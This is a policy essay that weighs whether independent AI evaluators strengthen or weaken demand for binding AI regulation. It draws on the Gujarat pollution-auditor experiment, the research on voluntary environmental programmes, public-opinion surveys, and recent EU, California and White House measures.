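The best experiment on how outside auditors behave comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Under the existing rules, each plant in the experiment chose a private auditor and paid it directly. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different rules.

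The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new audit system. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover real measurements. Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat about 20% of the readings, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the same agencies checked a random sample of them for comparison.

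Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also reduced the plants' average air and water pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

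Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

This is strong evidence that the terms an auditor works under can affect what it reports, as evaluators who insist on independence have long argued. It is weaker evidence for any particular reform, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together. They have some evidence from outside the experiment that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but they can't say how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The trial therefore doesn't establish that a common fund for AI evaluators would make the evaluators much more candid.

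The trial applies only partly to AI. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes the auditors' most obvious motive for lying, but it still needs companies to invite it back. An evaluator that wanted to please a company would also rarely need to falsify a number. It could choose an easier test or soften a sentence, either of which is harder to detect than a false pollution reading.

The most important difference is that Gujarat had a regulator with the power to punish plants. Plants that broke their pollution limits risked fines or closure, and they probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more truthful reports. Better terms might make AI evaluators more accurate in the same way, but there is less reason to think that accuracy alone would make the companies safer, since few officials have the power to act on what METR finds.

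Repeat checks might work even better for AI than for factories, because pollution changes from week to week but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version, and readers would learn whether the first evaluator had missed something or been too generous.

Gujarat offers the defenders some support, because the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed beforehand that the old audits were unreliable. Some audits cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator hardly looked at the reports. The bad audits wasted money and left the pollution in place, but they probably didn't reassure the regulator much. If officials are equally suspicious of AI evaluations, poor ones will mislead them less than critics fear, but officials will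 also be harder to convince with good ones.

### A certificate before a fire

In a much worse example from the garment industry, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people in September 2012, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary labour standard that covers workers' health and safety.

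A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but a safety inspection is supposed to make sure that people can get out whatever the cause. A buyer who saw the certificate would have trusted the building more than they should have.

The case shows that a respected form of outside approval can be badly wrong about a basic danger, but not how often this happens. People remember Ali Enterprises because of the fire. Learning whether certificates generally made workers safer or made buyers careless would require comparing many certified and uncertified factories.

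METR and UK AISI don't certify models, and they say so. A reader who treats their reports as certificates could make the same mistake as a clothing buyer who relies too heavily on a factory audit. The danger would be greater if the industry adopted formal grades, such as the assurance levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper tries to reduce this risk by asking auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw the conclusions automatically when those conditions change. AI systems usually change faster than factories, and the paper warns that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

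### Voluntary action and support for stricter laws

Environmental policy also offers the most direct evidence on whether voluntary action weakens demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

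Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This is a problem for defenders of voluntary evaluation, particularly because the groups included activists and officials, who follow the issue closely and might be expected to be harder to placate than the average voter.

But other research has found the opposite. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler conducted two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They considered that a company's decision might convince people that the problem was solved, or might draw attention to a problem that needed a law. They found that announcements of corporate changes could increase support for legislation, although the effect varied with political orientation.

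The studies may be compatible, because they measured support for different laws. Dana and Nadler looked at laws requiring the practice that companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues looked at rules that went well beyond the voluntary programme. For example, a supermarket that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the change is affordable, so a law requiring others to switch seems reasonable. But the same switch might make a ban on egg farming look excessive.

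If AI follows this pattern, voluntary testing would make it easier to pass a law that requires testing, and harder to pass one that lets a regulator block a release or halt a training run. That would explain much of the dispute, since defenders who want compulsory evaluations could be right that their work helps, and Alfour could be right that the same work hinders the ban he wants on dangerous capabilities. This is only a guess from two lines of research on other industries, but it is more useful than predicting a general rise or fall in demand for regulation.

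The point at which outside scrutiny does as much good as harm also depends on which law is being considered. In an invented example, an evaluator raises the chance of a testing requirement by five percentage points and lowers the chance of a power to block releases by two. If the testing requirement is worth 10 units and the blocking power 100, the expected gain is half a unit and the expected loss is two.

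AI companies are now closer to the conditions under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Outside testing has become normal at the largest companies, and several of their leaders have signed the same voluntary accord. But an evaluation only measures a danger, while an environmental programme usually promises to reduce the harm, so an evaluation gives people less reason to think that someone has dealt with the problem. The evaluator's independence could counteract this by making the reassurance more believable.

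*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* argues that shallow voluntary measures can suit a whole industry, because no company gains an advantage over its competitors and all of them get some protection from political pressure. But it raises the possibility that citizens will turn against such measures if somebody publicly denounces them as shallow or dishonest. Evaluators are well placed to do this if their contracts let them. METR warned that its work with OpenAI was not robust oversight. That warning may therefore have done more to preserve demand for a law than a favourable report without it would have done to weaken that demand.

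### What people already think about AI rules

No comparable experiment on AI settles the matter. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) comes closest among recent international studies. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

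People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but their preference for governments over companies was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in Britain, America, Germany and China wanted governments in charge, but Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People rated even the less popular options above the midpoint.

So people would like governments to regulate AI, but many would tolerate companies regulating themselves, and voluntary measures could therefore satisfy them. However, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might be less willing to let companies decide whether to release a model that could help build a weapon.

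Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology companies made no significant difference. If this reflects cause and effect, evaluators are more likely to weaken demand for regulation by making AI seem safe than by making OpenAI seem trustworthy. A survey like this can't establish the cause, since people who favour regulation for some other reason may also be more willing to call AI risky.

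American polls show clearer opposition to voluntary arrangements. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review. Similarly, 62% preferred government-led safety standards, and 24% preferred company-led ones.

The same poll offers weak evidence of the effect that critics fear. Support for banning local data centres was 57%, but it fell to 38% when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative. Only 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules. A moderate option drew people away from a drastic one, much as the voluntary programmes did in the environmental experiments. However, the moderate option here was safety standards, so the result doesn't show that company promises or outside evaluations would have the same effect.

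People also seem suspicious of the industry's motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 American adults. 43% thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A third said they didn't know enough to judge. Four in five favoured letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". Someone has to find the risk before the government can act on it, so support for this power is also, in a way, support for good testing.

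These majorities would hold even if outside checks reassured a fair number of voters. If hearing about METR persuaded 10% of all voters to switch from required review to voluntary review, required review would still lead by 55% to 32%. American companies could nevertheless choose their own outside testers in autumn 2026, so a lack of public agreement can't be the main obstacle to binding rules.

Reassurance could still do harm that an opinion poll wouldn't detect. A voter may tell a pollster that review should be compulsory, then do nothing because the issue no longer seems urgent. A wavering legislator may accept a lobbyist's claim that the companies already submit to independent tests. Malhotra and colleagues' findings about activists and officials are more relevant to these dangers than any survey of the general public.

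### Laws that copied the voluntary practice, and an accord that didn't need one

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best example for defenders of outside evaluation. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company tries and fails to find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, whose duties are binding.

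Under the second exception, if there were no competent evaluators, a company could sign the code, look for one without success, and release its model without an outside test. This counts in the evaluators' favour, because the 2023 pilots and the work that followed helped to produce people who could do the job. But a clause about evaluators doesn't show that they persuaded anyone to write it.

California has taken smaller steps. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The rule clearly builds on voluntary practice, since developers would otherwise have had little to disclose. AB 1405, a bill from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It would have addressed some of the problems found in Gujarat, but wouldn't have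 given anyone the power to stop a release.

A law that copies existing practice can also copy its faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that early norms about access and disclosure shape what later oversight "can realistically demand". If companies have spent years giving testers a few days and a single connection to the model, a legislature may write that into law and consider the matter settled. Evaluators who hold out for better terms now are therefore also influencing any later law, and accepting bad terms may lower the standard for everybody.

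Evaluators can also weaken support for binding rules when they appear to have a financial interest in them. Leicht describes how Dan Hendrycks, a prominent figure in AI safety, was involved both in drafting SB 1047 and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support for the bill. Some funders support both evaluators and organisations that want evaluations to become compulsory, so opponents can present the whole effort as an industry lobbying to create demand for its own services. Leicht would separate the people who test models from those who campaign to require testing. That would reduce this risk, but it would also discourage evaluators from saying publicly that voluntary tests are not enough.

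The White House Accord of September 2026 is better evidence for the critics. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major AI companies committed to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide, but the Accord is voluntary. OpenAI later presented its November agreements with METR, Apollo and others as fulfilling the Accord. OpenAI could thus meet an official standard by choosing its own evaluators.

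The White House had already secured a set of voluntary commitments in 2023, and the G7, Canada and the Seoul summit produced others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked 16 companies against 30 indicators based on the 2023 commitments, using information public by the end of 2024. It warns that voluntary commitments can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The government was still asking companies for voluntary commitments three years after the 2023 set.

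Governments sometimes turn to voluntary agreements when they can't or don't want to pass a law, so these agreements didn't necessarily make later laws less likely. If the White House was never going to support compulsory audits in 2026, the Accord didn't displace a law and may have got the companies to accept a little more scrutiny than they otherwise would have. To show that it displaced a law, one would want to find legislators who dropped their support for a binding rule because of the Accord, or lobbyists who persuaded them to.

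| Measure | What it does with outside checks | Model for a rule, or a reason to avoid one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories agree to outside evaluation, with exceptions | Mostly a model |
| California's SB 53 | Makes developers disclose evaluators' involvement | A model for disclosure only |
| California's AB 1405 (proposed) | Would register auditors and regulate their conduct | A model for better auditors |
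| White House Accord | Companies promise to use external auditors | Possibly a reason to avoid a rule |

Alfour also claims in his essay that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with companies against regulation, but he doesn't name a bill that an evaluator opposed. Such an example would be much stronger evidence than anything in these cases, because it would show an evaluator working against a rule directly, not just through the impression its tests create.

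### When a test becomes a legal defence

Outside approval would have a more obvious downside if it protected companies in court. Under an early version of California's SB 813, a private body approved by the state could have certified an AI model, and the developer could then have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damaged property.

Supporters could argue that the protection would persuade companies to accept stricter checks than they would volunteer for. But it would also make a lenient certifier valuable. If a company has a 30% chance of losing a $100 million judgment, a certificate that reduces that chance to 10% is worth $20 million to it, even if the model is no safer. That is far more than the few hundred dollars for which the auditors in Gujarat slanted their reports.

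Under SB 813, a mistaken certificate would have led the public to trust a model too much and also made it harder for people injured by the model to win compensation. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful even when no regulator exists, so weakening it could remove the closest thing to a binding rule.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, already provides a defence for a company that discovers its own violation through methods such as adversarial testing. But the law mainly covers matters such as unlawful discrimination and deliberate manipulation, and it doesn't reward a developer for having METR examine a frontier model before release.

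Even without a special law, a company accused of negligence could cite outside tests as evidence that it had been careful, though whether this would work depends on the case. A report that warned of a fault would help the plaintiff, which may give companies another reason to want control over what evaluators write. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists clear liability rules among the requirements for a good auditing system, and SB 813 shows how much the content of those rules matters.

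### Whether alarms raise demand

Defenders have a good reply to much of this criticism, which tends to assume that outside scrutiny reassures people. METR's most prominent work in 2026 was its account of the Hugging Face attack, which METR's president also described to senators. Someone who learned about AI mainly from METR that year would probably not have thought the problem was under control.

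Lundgren and Tallberg's results are consistent with this reply, because people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety relative to innovation. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where public support for regulation has responded strongly to prominent events. An evaluator who explains what happened in an incident and why it could happen again might turn a brief scandal into lasting pressure for a law.

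However, Congress was interested in the break-in before METR's report, so METR can take credit only for the demand that its details and testimony added, which nobody has measured. Leicht's concern also applies here, because legislators who hear several such accounts and pass nothing may be less frightened by the next one.

An experiment could settle some of this fairly cheaply. Researchers could show each legislative staffer one of four short accounts of a new model: no outside test, a clean result from METR, the same result with METR's main caveat in the first line, or an alarming result. They could then ask whether the staffer supports each of two bills, one requiring outside tests and another allowing a regulator to block the model. If the clean result lowered support for the blocking power and the caveat restored it, evaluators would know that clearer writing could prevent much of the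 harm. If support fell just as far with the caveat, careful reporting would not be enough, and evaluators would have a much stronger reason to campaign openly for the law.
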